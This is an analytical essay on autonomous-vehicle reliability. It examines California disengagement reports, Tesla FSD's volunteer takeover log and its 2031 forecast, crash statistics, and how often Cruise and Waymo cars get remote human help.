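It is unclear whether that agreement counts as a successful forecast. The paper describes 51 months of data, which would run to November 2018, but its count of 528 takeovers equals Waymo's total for the 2015 to 2017 reports alone. The calibration scores also call for some caution, because Waymo's reports gave only monthly totals and the researchers placed the takeovers at random within each month. This random placement makes the gaps between takeovers within a month look like the output of a simple random process, whatever the real gaps were like.

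### Four companies, 2017 to 2019

From December 2017, companies had to report the exact date of each disengagement. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) used the first two years of these dates for Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony AI, another robotaxi developer. They fitted three standard growth curves and a spline, a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern. They concluded that reliability was improving overall, with disengagement rates falling at every company except Zoox.

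Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same data with a simpler model. They added up each company's monthly disengagements, adjusted for miles, and estimated a constant percentage change per month. The last column below converts their estimates into yearly changes, with 95% intervals.

| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Change per year (from Pan and colleagues) |
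|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | about 0.1 to 0.05 | −22% (−47% to +13%) |
| Cruise | 154 | about 0.2 to 0.05 | −58% (−68% to −44%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | about 10 to 0.1 | −83% (−94% to −53%) |
| Zoox | 58 | constant at about 0.6 | +10% (−36% to +89%) |

The two papers agree on Cruise and Zoox. They also agree that Pony AI improved, but the hundredfold drop in the first analysis is weakly supported. All of Pony AI's disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that had hardly driven, and Hong and colleagues report very wide uncertainty for the company.

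The newer analysis could not rule out a flat trend for Waymo. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the apparent decline was within the range of chance. They wrote that "the honest action is to keep monitoring rather than to report progress". This result covers only those two years, which began after the large improvements of 2016 and after the 2017 reports that Waymo used as the baseline when it announced that its rate had halved.

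Neither analysis isolates the effect of driving experience. Hong and colleagues let the rate of disengagements per mile change with the date, then multiplied it by the miles each car drove. In that model, driving twice as far in a month doubles the expected number of disengagements, but miles from earlier months don't affect the rate. Cruise's rate fell over time, but better sensors, new code or different routes could have caused the decline as easily as accumulated driving.

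No published study appears to have fitted growth trends to later years of the reports. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, set up a public repository to make such data easier to find, but the disengagement file that Pan and colleagues (2026) took from it ends in November 2019.

### How the trends held up afterwards

The later California reports make it possible to check these curves against years that the researchers had not seen. For Waymo, a power law through its cumulative totals at the end of the 2015 and 2018 reporting years gives N(t) ≈ 4.0·t^0.344. The curve also comes close to the two years in between. It gives 467 disengagements by the end of 2016 and 516 by the end of 2017, when the actual totals were 465 and 528. Extending it gives the following forecasts:

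| Reporting year | Test miles | Forecast disengagements | Reported disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 103 | about 110 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 37 | 21 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 114 | 292 |

The curve's forecast for 2019 was very accurate. By 2021, after Waymo had introduced a new vehicle and moved into San Francisco, its forecast of disengagements was too low by a factor of 2.6. The forecast is still too low for 2025, when the curve implies more than 30,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo reported 19,234.

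Cruise's results were similar. If its disengagement rate had kept falling by 58% a year after 2019, it would have driven about 29,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and 164,000 in 2022. It reported 28,520 and 95,901. Zoox's flat trend implied that it would keep driving about 1,700 miles per disengagement, which was nearly right for 2020 (1,627) but far too low for 2022 (26,292).

In these three cases, the trend gave a good or at least usable forecast for the next year, but later forecasts were wrong, some too high and others too low. Three companies are too few to establish a rule, but this fits the recommendation by Zhao's group to use growth models as an aid to planning tests.

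The failures arise partly because a growth model treats each software change as a repair, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2020 that judging safety by extrapolating a trend would require a sound argument that every update makes the car more reliable. They thought nobody had yet produced such an argument and that it might be infeasible. Running simulator tests before each release and rerunning a library of old failures would help, but these tests can't cover situations nobody has thought to include.

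The models also treat a mile in 2021 as comparable to a mile in 2018, even though the driving changed. Waymo said in 2019 that it was concentrating on more difficult situations. The data analysed by Hong and colleagues did not include the car's speed, the type of road or the vehicle model, so they could not adjust for them. The written descriptions are little help. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an analysis of the 2017 to 2021 reports that found them repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct what had happened.

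The result also depends on which miles count as experience. During 2018, Waymo's cumulative test miles in the California reports grew 1.9-fold, while its national total grew 2.5-fold. The same fall in takeovers therefore implies a weaker learning effect when experience is measured in national miles.

### Why a takeover trend cannot show that a car is safe

Takeovers are common enough to count and deaths are very rare, so it is tempting to judge safety by the takeover trend. The direct evidence would take 275 million miles without a death, as the first section noted. Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, derived that figure in 2016 from the death rate of human drivers. If a self-driving car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance that it completes n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting p to the human rate and the chance to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives

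n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million miles

Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's estimate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

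*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's 5-billion-mile estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula above. It may not change the 5-billion-mile estimate much either, since that distance would involve about 43 deaths, enough for the normal distribution to be a fair approximation.

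The number of fatality-free miles required depends on what the assessor believes before the test. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles would give 95% confidence if the assessor starts with some belief that the cars are already 100 times safer than human drivers, and otherwise holds the least favourable beliefs consistent with that. An assessor who is 90% sure in advance needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. But someone has to justify the 90%, for example by verifying a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop.

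A falling takeover rate can't supply that justification alone, because takeovers and crashes do not keep a fixed ratio. In the early data that Banerjee and colleagues studied, Waymo had one accident for every 18 disengagements and Cruise one for every 20, while Nissan had one for 135 and Delphi one for 572. (Nissan and Delphi had only one accident each, so their ratios are very uncertain.)

The ratio can also change within one company as its drivers get used to better software. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and its safety driver catches 99 of them. An update cuts the errors to 40, but the driver now pays less attention and catches 38. Takeovers fall by more than 60%, but uncaught errors double from one to two.

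There is some evidence for this loss of attention. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers reacted more slowly as cumulative miles grew, but the correlations were weak, at 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz. At Waymo, miles account for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times, so the effect may be much smaller than in the example.

Backup systems raise a similar problem. Zhao's group points out that a backup's success rate depends on which errors the main software makes, and that an update changes the mix of errors. An emergency brake that stops the car in 99% of dangerous situations before an update might work in a smaller share of them afterward.

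It also takes longer to discover that an update has made a rare event more common. If an update increases takeovers fivefold, from one per 20,000 miles to one per 4,000, a test fleet's operator will probably notice within days. But if an update raises the death rate from one per 200 million miles to one per 50 million, the fleet will drive 50 million miles on average before the first death, and a single death would not prove that the rate had changed.

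Zhao and colleagues think takeover forecasts could be one source of the starting belief in a safety calculation. Analysts would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the logs and add the dangerous moments that neither the driver nor the software recognised, which California's public reports did not include. They would also have to check that predictions made with 99% confidence come true about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely done for growth models. The group thinks better monitoring might make the logs good enough.

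## Tesla's driver-supervised system and the owners' takeover log

California's reports left out Tesla, whose customers supervise far more automated driving than any test fleet. In early 2026 they drove more than 20 million miles a day with FSD, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). At that pace, they would match the total mileage of Waymo's driverless cars through August 2026 in about ten days. Tesla's cars would need far less help than other companies' if mileage alone decided how much help a car needs. Tesla does not publish its takeover rate, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from a log that volunteers keep.

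### What Tesla takes from its customers' driving

A car running FSD has eight cameras and an onboard computer that runs the neural networks that choose its path. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, says the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The training clips include critical situations that most drivers never encounter. Many of the clips come from customers' cars, and in Europe trained staff also drove about 2 million miles by hand to supply examples. Takeovers point to possible faults, and version 14.3.2 began recording the driver's reason for each takeover.

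Older versions relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote. Version 12 replaced those rules with a single network that turns camera images into driving decisions. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving*, reports that Tesla made this change for city driving early in 2024 and for highways only at the end of September. After the switch, extra driving data could improve the car's decisions without engineers writing new rules.

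The hardware also changed between versions 12 and 13. Tesla released version 13 at the end of 2024 only for cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer, and owners with Hardware 3 had to wait. Comparing the two versions therefore partly means comparing different cars.

### How the tracker counts takeovers

Elias Martinez runs the *FSD Community Tracker*, where Tesla owners submit records of their drives. The tracker counts a disengagement when the driver has to steer, brake or press the accelerator to prevent unsafe driving, including when the car brakes hard for no reason and might be hit from behind. A light tap on the accelerator to hurry the car along is an "intervention" and does not count. Correcting the speed with the scroll wheel or using the turn signal does not count either.

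The drivers themselves decide whether a disengagement was critical. Waymo checks its test drivers' takeovers by rerunning them in simulation, but nobody does this for the Tesla drivers' disengagements.

The sample is also small. Electrek's 2025 article *Tesla self-driving videos don't do anything, give us the data* found about 40,000 logged miles for version 13.2.9. Tesla's submission shows that North American owners with Hardware 4 drove 512 million miles with FSD in the second quarter of that year alone, so the tracker captured less than one mile in ten thousand.

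Tesla evidently has much better data. In 2024 it published two months of progress updates that cited improvements such as a "4x" increase in miles between disengagements, but it never gave the starting figure. Musk has shared the tracker's results approvingly, and in January 2025 he called a rise from 85 to 724 highway miles per critical takeover "exponential improvement". Hetzner points out that the city figure had risen only from 21 to 40 miles, and that the older highway figure included builds from before the switch to learned driving.

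### From 128 miles to about 1,950

In 2026, Dominik Roth extracted the tracker's underlying data and chose the build with the most data for each major version. The table adds approximate release dates and the total distance owners had driven with FSD.

| Version | Approximate date | Miles per critical disengagement | Total FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | mid-2022 | 128 | – |
| 11.4.4 | mid-2023 | 208 | – |
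| 12.6.4 | early 2025 | 209 | – |
| 13.2.9 | spring 2025 | 395 | 4.5 billion |
| 14.2.2.5 | early 2026 | 1,051 | 8.2 billion |
| 14, all builds | June 2026 | about 1,950 | about 11 billion |

(The 4.5 billion total comes from Electrek's 2025 article, when 13.2.9 was the current version. The last total is an interpolation between the 8.2 billion of February 2026 and the roughly 12 billion that Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* gives for July.)

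The figure rose 15-fold in about four years, doubling about every 12 months on average. From mid-2022 to early 2025 it rose by only 63%, a rate at which doubling would take nearly four years. It then rose more than ninefold in about 16 months.

Between versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4, Tesla switched to learned driving and owners drove many more miles, but the published takeover rate stayed flat. The switch may still have helped. By early 2025, newer cars had moved on to version 13, so the 12.6.4 figure probably comes mostly from cars with the older computer.

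The mileage totals begin in spring 2025, so the experience exponent can be computed from then on. Miles per critical takeover rose 4.9-fold while total miles rose 2.4-fold, so b = ln 4.9 / ln 2.4, or about 1.8. If that relationship held, each doubling of total miles would go with a 71% drop in the takeover rate. For the whole series, the exponent depends on how many miles owners had driven by mid-2022. A starting total of 50 million miles would give an exponent of about 0.5, and 500 million would give about 0.9.

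An exponent of 1.8 is three times the top of the range that NIST calls typical of industrial tests. Accumulated driving is very unlikely to have had such a strong effect. The high exponent more likely reflects other improvements, such as new networks, that arrived while the mileage was growing.

FSD mileage is also a poor measure of what the network learns from. Between January and October 2025, North American owners manually drove Teslas with modern safety features about 25 billion miles, 13 times as far as Hardware 4 cars drove with FSD. Since the network imitates human drivers, manual driving may be at least as useful for training as FSD driving. Tesla's FSD total also includes uneventful freeway miles, whether or not Tesla trains on the video.

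Improvements to FSD can also increase mileage, because people use it more when it works better. Tesla attributes owners' growing use of FSD on city streets to the release of version 13. Some of the mileage growth therefore happened because owners had less reason to take over, and a plot of takeovers against miles would look much the same even if the software had learned nothing from those miles.

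### The version 14.1 spike

Tesla began releasing version 14 to customers in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement after about 4,000 logged miles. The tracker's figure for 14.1 later rose to about 9,300 miles, roughly 20 times the figure for version 13. The figures for 14.2 and 14.3 were much lower, at about 1,640 and 1,750 miles. To many people, it looked as if the system had improved greatly and then got worse.

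One of three explanations Roth tested was that the sample had come to include more new drivers, who might take over more readily. Only early-access users had version 14.1, but Tesla released 14.2 to about 1.5 million cars with a free 30-day trial. Roth compared all testers with those who had logged at least 50 miles. He rejected the explanation because the share of drives without a critical disengagement never differed by more than half a percentage point between the two groups.

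I don't think that test settles the question, because half a percentage point is a large difference when the events are this rare. With 14.1, critical disengagements occurred on about 0.2% of drives among drivers with at least 50 miles and 0.6% among all drivers, a threefold difference. With 14.2, the rate was about 1.1% in both groups. The apparent increase is therefore more than fivefold among drivers who pass the filter but less than twofold among all drivers. Much of the increase seems to come from excluding drivers with fewer than 50 miles.

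In his second test, Roth checked whether the software had really declined. Among the 17 testers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, the average share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points, and 12 of the 17 improved or stayed level. If each tester had been equally likely to go up or down, 12 or more would have gone up about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. The test also can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1, because it groups all of version 14 together. Roth says these 17 testers had at least one critical disengagement on each version, so the comparison leaves out the drivers for whom the software worked best.

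Roth favors the explanation that 14.1 had too little data. This is plausible, since one or two takeovers can change such a figure greatly. But he supports it with a confidence interval he calls "wide", and the interval in his published code runs only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would require about 20,000 critical takeovers, so something is wrong with it.

Electrek's early figure is also hard to reconcile with the later one. It implies five or six critical takeovers in about the first 4,000 miles. To raise the average to 9,300 miles per critical takeover, testers would have had to drive roughly 50,000 more miles without another. More likely, the later figure excluded some of the early takeovers, perhaps through the same 50-mile filter.

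The figures for 14.2 and 14.3 are a better guide to version 14. They're about four times the tracker's average of 444 miles for version 13.2, a large improvement but smaller than the five- to eightfold gain that Roth reports.

Roth also found what was probably a real fault. The share of drives with no disengagement of any kind fell from 83% with 14.2 to 65% with 14.3, a drop he traces to 14.3.2. In that build, Tesla had rewritten the software that translates its networks into instructions for the car's computer, and owners complained of sudden braking and navigation errors. Tesla had also just started asking for the reason behind each takeover, which might have led people to log more takeovers, but the share recovered with 14.3.3, which points to a fault in the car. Critical disengagements stayed as rare as before, so anyone tracking only those would have missed the problem.

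### Testing the forecast for 2031

Roth extended the trend to estimate when FSD will need takeovers as rarely as Waymo's cars did when Waymo removed its safety drivers. He puts that threshold at 30,000 city miles between takeovers, which he converts to 48,000 miles on all roads, about 25 times the June 2026 figure. Using a doubling time of 0.97 years, he estimates that FSD will reach the threshold around 2031, with a 90% range of 2030 to 2033.

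The forecast uses the six figures in the table above and gives each one twice the weight of the one before it, so the two from version 14 carry 76% of the weight. Those two aren't independent, because the combined version 14 figure includes drives with 14.2.2.5. Several dates are also wrong. For example, Roth's code places 13.2.9 in mid-2024, months before Tesla released version 13.

Redoing the calculation shows how much these choices matter:

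| Change to Roth's calculation | Year FSD reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 2031 |
| Use the release dates in the table above | 2030 |
| Give all six figures equal weight | 2032 |
| Leave out the combined version 14 figure | late 2032 |
| Set the threshold at 10,000 miles | late 2028 |
| Set the threshold at 700,000 miles | 2034 |

The choice of threshold matters most. Electrek suggested that 10,000 miles would be enough for driving without supervision, probably in limited areas. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD at Tesla, said critical interventions should become as rare as collisions are for human drivers, which gives the 700,000-mile threshold.

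Roth's 30,000 miles is close to Waymo's short-lived 2020 peak in California, but there is no sign that Waymo used that figure as a pass mark. Waymo's trained drivers and Tesla's customers also take over for different reasons, so equal figures wouldn't mean the cars were equally capable.

In Roth's breakdown by state, testers drove about 2,500 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. In Florida they drove 13,845 miles without one, and Roth treats this distance as a minimum for the true average. By the rule of three, though, the true average could be as low as 4,600 miles per critical disengagement. Roth also assumes that every state will improve at the same rate, which nobody has shown.

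The year 2031 is still a plausible guess, but six data points from a period of very uneven progress can't narrow the date to within three years either way, let alone show that the trend will continue through another 25-fold improvement.

### Who keeps logging, and how far they trust the car

Roth recovered records from 387 testers, who chose to take part and tend to be experienced enthusiasts. People who find FSD stressful on their commute will probably stop using it and stop logging. Roth noticed that a few version 14 testers had one critical event and then stopped driving.

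Suppose half of a log's miles come from places where FSD needs one critical takeover per 4,000 miles, and half from places where it needs one per 400. The log will average about 730 miles per critical takeover. If drivers in the harder places then cut their FSD miles by 80%, the average rises to 1,600, even though the software hasn't changed.

Growing trust can also reduce the number of takeovers owners log, as it can with test drivers. An owner who used to brake 60 metres from a red light might learn to wait until 40 metres, and find that the car stops by itself. This avoids an unnecessary takeover, but leaves the owner less time to act if the car doesn't stop. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, including whether drivers get enough warning to intervene safely.

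Tesla's tests in Europe show how much the choice of roads and drivers can affect takeover rates. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeated city routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Over 611 runs and about 14,000 miles, they had to take over at traffic lights 846 times, or about once every 17 miles. Tesla classed none of these events as safety-critical. However, its rules called for a takeover to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation, and the volunteer tracker treats running a red light as critical. The routes were deliberately hard and the network had not trained on them, so this isn't FSD's normal rate. But the tracker's data come from quite different conditions, with a few hundred enthusiasts driving on familiar American roads.

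### What happened to crashes

Crash rates are a partial check on the trust explanation. If owners were taking over less only because they had become careless, crashes should have risen. Tesla makes this argument in its European submission, where it says that collision rates and disengagements both fell while owners drove more. It gives no disengagement figures there, but it gives crashes by road type. The table shows major collisions (those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed) per million miles for Hardware 4 cars in North America.

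| Road type | January–October 2024 | January–October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% |
| Local | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% |

Only the fall on urban collectors, the mid-sized streets that carry much city traffic, is clearly more than chance. The overall rate fell by 20%, and would have fallen by about 26% if owners had not shifted toward city streets, where crashes are more common. This is evidence of a real improvement from 2024 to 2025. But most of the decline on urban collectors came in the third quarter of 2024, before version 13 came out.

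These figures measure the car and its supervisor together. In February 2026, Tesla published a rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles. Owners make one critical takeover per 1,950 miles, or about 2,700 for every major collision. Many of those takeovers probably prevented nothing, but if even one in a hundred avoided a major collision, an unsupervised car would have about 28 times as many.

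Tesla also reports that in 2025, FSD's major collision rate was 40% to 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather or time of day, so FSD's rate may be lower because owners use it when driving is easy. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismisses Tesla's published comparisons as "marketing puffery". The comparison with the average American car is the weakest, because that car is more than 12 years old and Tesla had to estimate its split between highway and other roads from Tesla's own manually driven fleet.

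Those comparisons rely on Tesla's own data, which count a crash if FSD was active in the five seconds before impact. Federal rules are broader, requiring companies to report crashes in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (Anderson) lists the triggers for reporting: an airbag deployment, a tow-away, an injury, a death, or a struck pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla's monthly total rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Four of the July crashes killed seven people. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

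The federal totals combine FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, and don't include the distance driven. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, compares the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Crashes in which airbags deployed rose 160% on highways, to 536, and 186% on other roads, to 414.

Much of that rise comes from more driving. Owners averaged 11 million miles a day in the second quarter of 2025 and 14.1 million in the third, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). Between February and July 2026 they averaged roughly 25 million, about twice as many. Motorhead notes that the share driven off the highway also grew, from 36% to 42%. Together, these changes would multiply highway miles by about 1.8 and other miles by 2.3, while crashes multiplied by 2.6 on highways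 and 2.9 elsewhere.

Crashes appear to have grown somewhat faster than miles on both kinds of road, and the shift to city driving does not explain it. The estimate is rough. If daily mileage had grown 2.5-fold instead of doubling, the crash rate off the highway would not have changed. Changes in Autopilot use could also distort the comparison. Lambert reports that Tesla redacted the software version and crash description for the July fatal crashes, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell the two systems apart.

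Even so, in the owners' takeover log, critical takeovers per mile fell by about 80% from version 13.2.9 to June 2026. If the need for human help had fallen that much and owners had stayed equally alert, the crash rate should have dropped noticeably too, but the federal reports show no such drop. Part of the reason may be that some crashes are other drivers' fault and would continue however good FSD became. Owners may also have become less attentive. We can't tell from the available data how much each contributed.

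### Fleet scale and the "false summit"

Tesla's best argument is that its fleet encounters rare events more often. A situation that occurs once in 100 million miles would come up about every four days in a fleet driving 25 million miles a day. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they might not encounter it for months. Tesla also gathers this experience across the continent, including in snow and on country roads, from customers who buy the cars and supervise them unpaid.

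Roth adds that the same scale would help with deployment. Waymo prepares detailed maps of each new city and had about 3,000 robotaxis when he wrote, while Tesla sells about 1.8 million cars a year. If FSD became reliable enough, Tesla could offer driverless operation through a software update. This assumes that existing cars have the necessary sensors, computing power and backup systems, which is one of the main points in dispute.

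In August 2026, Waymo described improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as "a false summit", a point that looks like the top of the mountain until you reach it. In *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Lambert (2026) interpreted the remark as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo didn't name the company.

Waymo argues, among other things, that supervision hides what the car would have done alone. Tesla can try to work that out in simulation, but it would have to simulate its car's mistakes and other people's reactions accurately. More supervised miles provide more examples, but they still don't show what the car would have done without supervision.

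Waymo also thinks a driverless car needs a different design from a Level 2 system. A Level 2 system can rely on a human when a camera is blinded or the software can't interpret a scene, while a driverless car needs its own backups, such as Waymo's extra sensors and separate checking software. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. A falling takeover rate is poor evidence about such failures, because a human driver is there to cover for them.

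Tesla reasonably points out in its European submission that SAE's levels describe who is responsible for the driving, so calling FSD Level 2 doesn't prove that the software is less capable than a Level 4 system. Waymo also used safety drivers for years before it removed them, so supervised miles clearly can help build a driverless car.

People still disagree about whether they're enough, and whether relying on cameras and a single large network leaves too many failures without a backup. Waymo isn't a neutral judge, but it is right that Tesla's supervised miles can't show how often a mistake becomes a crash when nobody is there to catch it. Measuring that requires cars without supervisors. Tesla has run a small robotaxi fleet that way since January 2026, though remote staff sometimes drive the cars.

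## Remote human help at Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

Cars without a safety driver still get help from remote staff and roadside crews, but takeover counts don't include that help. Finding out whether these cars need people less as they gain experience would require counting it, and the companies mostly don't publish those numbers.

### What happens when a car asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Most described a similar arrangement. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, likened its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's reply gave the fullest account of a single request. Suppose a fallen branch half blocks a street:

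1. The car's software sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently go on alone, as an extra check.
2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path around the branch. Signals typically take 0.15 seconds each way to Waymo's American centres and 0.25 seconds to those in the Philippines. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.
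4. Meanwhile, the software keeps control of the car. In the "vast majority" of cases, it settles its own question before the agent answers.
5. If the advice arrives in time to matter, the software checks it against what the sensors show. It can follow the advice, delay or refuse. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it.
6. The agent returns to the pool. If the car has crashed, a senior team in the United States deals with the police, the rider and the tow truck.

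Some requests have nothing to do with driving. An agent may only have to check whether a rider has left or whether the cabin is clean.

Delay matters far more in remote driving, where the person steers the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving unsafe. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels almost 5 metres in that time. Late advice to a car that drives itself should mostly just delay the car, because it still brakes for obstacles. Wrong advice can do more harm, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

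Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training.

### Cruise: no takeovers, but a request every few miles

Cruise's takeover record in California had improved every year, and in 2023 the company reported no disengagements for its test cars. But its driverless cars regularly got help from a remote operations centre, and the disengagement reports did not cover that help.

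In November 2023, the public learned how often Cruise's cars needed human help. Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, quotes the New York Times as reporting that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each of its cars in San Francisco, where it had half of its fleet of 400. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News. According to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), he said that the mileage figure counted how often a car opened a remote session, and that the car resolved many of these before a human looked.

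Vogt also wrote that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex cities, the technology site TechYes reported. Cruise employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. These figures are consistent, because each assistant would be helping fewer than one car at a time on average, from 0.3 (15 cars at the 2% rate) to 0.8 (20 cars at the 4% rate). The 1.5 workers per car included all operations staff, so that figure doesn't contradict the ratio of remote assistants to cars.

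Cruise drove about two million driverless miles in California in 2023, according to GM Authority's *Cruise traveled 2 million driverless miles in California in 2023* (2024). At one remote session every 2.5 to 5 miles, that is 400,000 to 800,000 sessions, in roughly the same year that its safety drivers reported no disengagements. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the safety drivers' takeover rate at one per 195,000 miles. Even at that rate, remote sessions in the driverless cars were about 39,000 times as frequent, assuming one session every 5 miles.

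Both figures can be correct. A safety driver's takeover counted if safe operation required it, while a car could open a remote help session because its software could not determine which side of a traffic cone to pass. The takeover figure therefore doesn't measure how much the cars depended on people.

Cruise never published an earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell whether sessions had become rarer with experience. Vogt saw little reason to reduce them, writing that the rate was already so low that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says* reports that he replied "Why?" when asked whether remote oversight could ever end. A company may stop trying to reduce human help once it is cheap enough, even if the software could still improve.

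The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service happened a month before these disclosures. In early October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who ended up trapped under a Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the person about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Later that month, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, and the company took its cars off the road nationwide. By early 2024, Cruise faced several investigations, including one by the US Justice Department, according to Carrier Management (2024). Shepardson reported for Reuters that Cruise agreed to pay $112,500, the maximum penalty, for failing to promptly give California's utilities commission complete information about a serious crash. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

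The takeover figures were unlikely to reveal this risk. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023. An event that happens once in 5 million miles would have only about an 11% chance of happening in the 583,624 miles that its test cars drove with safety drivers that year. If it had happened, the safety driver would probably have kept the car still, and the record would have shown a single disengagement. Remote staff were no safeguard either. Waymo, whose system works in a similar way, says that remote assistance isn't meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

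A single crash also doesn't show that Cruise's software had stopped improving, and its test cars may well have needed fewer takeovers every year. But the number of takeovers didn't measure how a car behaved after a collision or how openly the company dealt with regulators. Cruise lost its permits and its reputation because of problems in those two areas.

### Waymo: about 43 cars per remote assistant

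Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

The 70 are the people on duty, so the total staff must be larger. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 290 people working 40 hours each. On that basis, there are about 10 cars per remote assistance employee. Neither ratio includes roadside crews, mechanics or the staff who talk to riders.

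The ratio of cars to agents also isn't enough to calculate how many times people help the cars per mile, because that depends on how busy the agents are. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If an average request takes an agent 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, people help the cars about once every 6 miles. If agents are busy only 5% of the time, they help about once every 57 miles.

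A rising ratio of cars to agents also would not prove that the cars needed less help. If Waymo doubled its fleet and kept 70 agents on duty, each would cover 86 cars. This could happen because the software sent fewer requests per car, because agents handled requests faster, or because cars waited longer for an answer. Comparing Waymo's 43 cars per agent with Cruise's 15 to 20 is even less informative, since the two companies' cars may request help in different circumstances.

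Waymo says that improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile over time, and it expects this to continue. This is probably the most relevant statement any company has made on whether driverless cars need less help as they gain experience. But Waymo gave no figures, calling them trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair point, but Waymo could publish the number of requests that a person answered instead.

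The other six companies also refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, replied that its rate was changing too fast for past figures to be a guide, and that companies measure it differently. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies".

### When hundreds of cars needed help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. This worked for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

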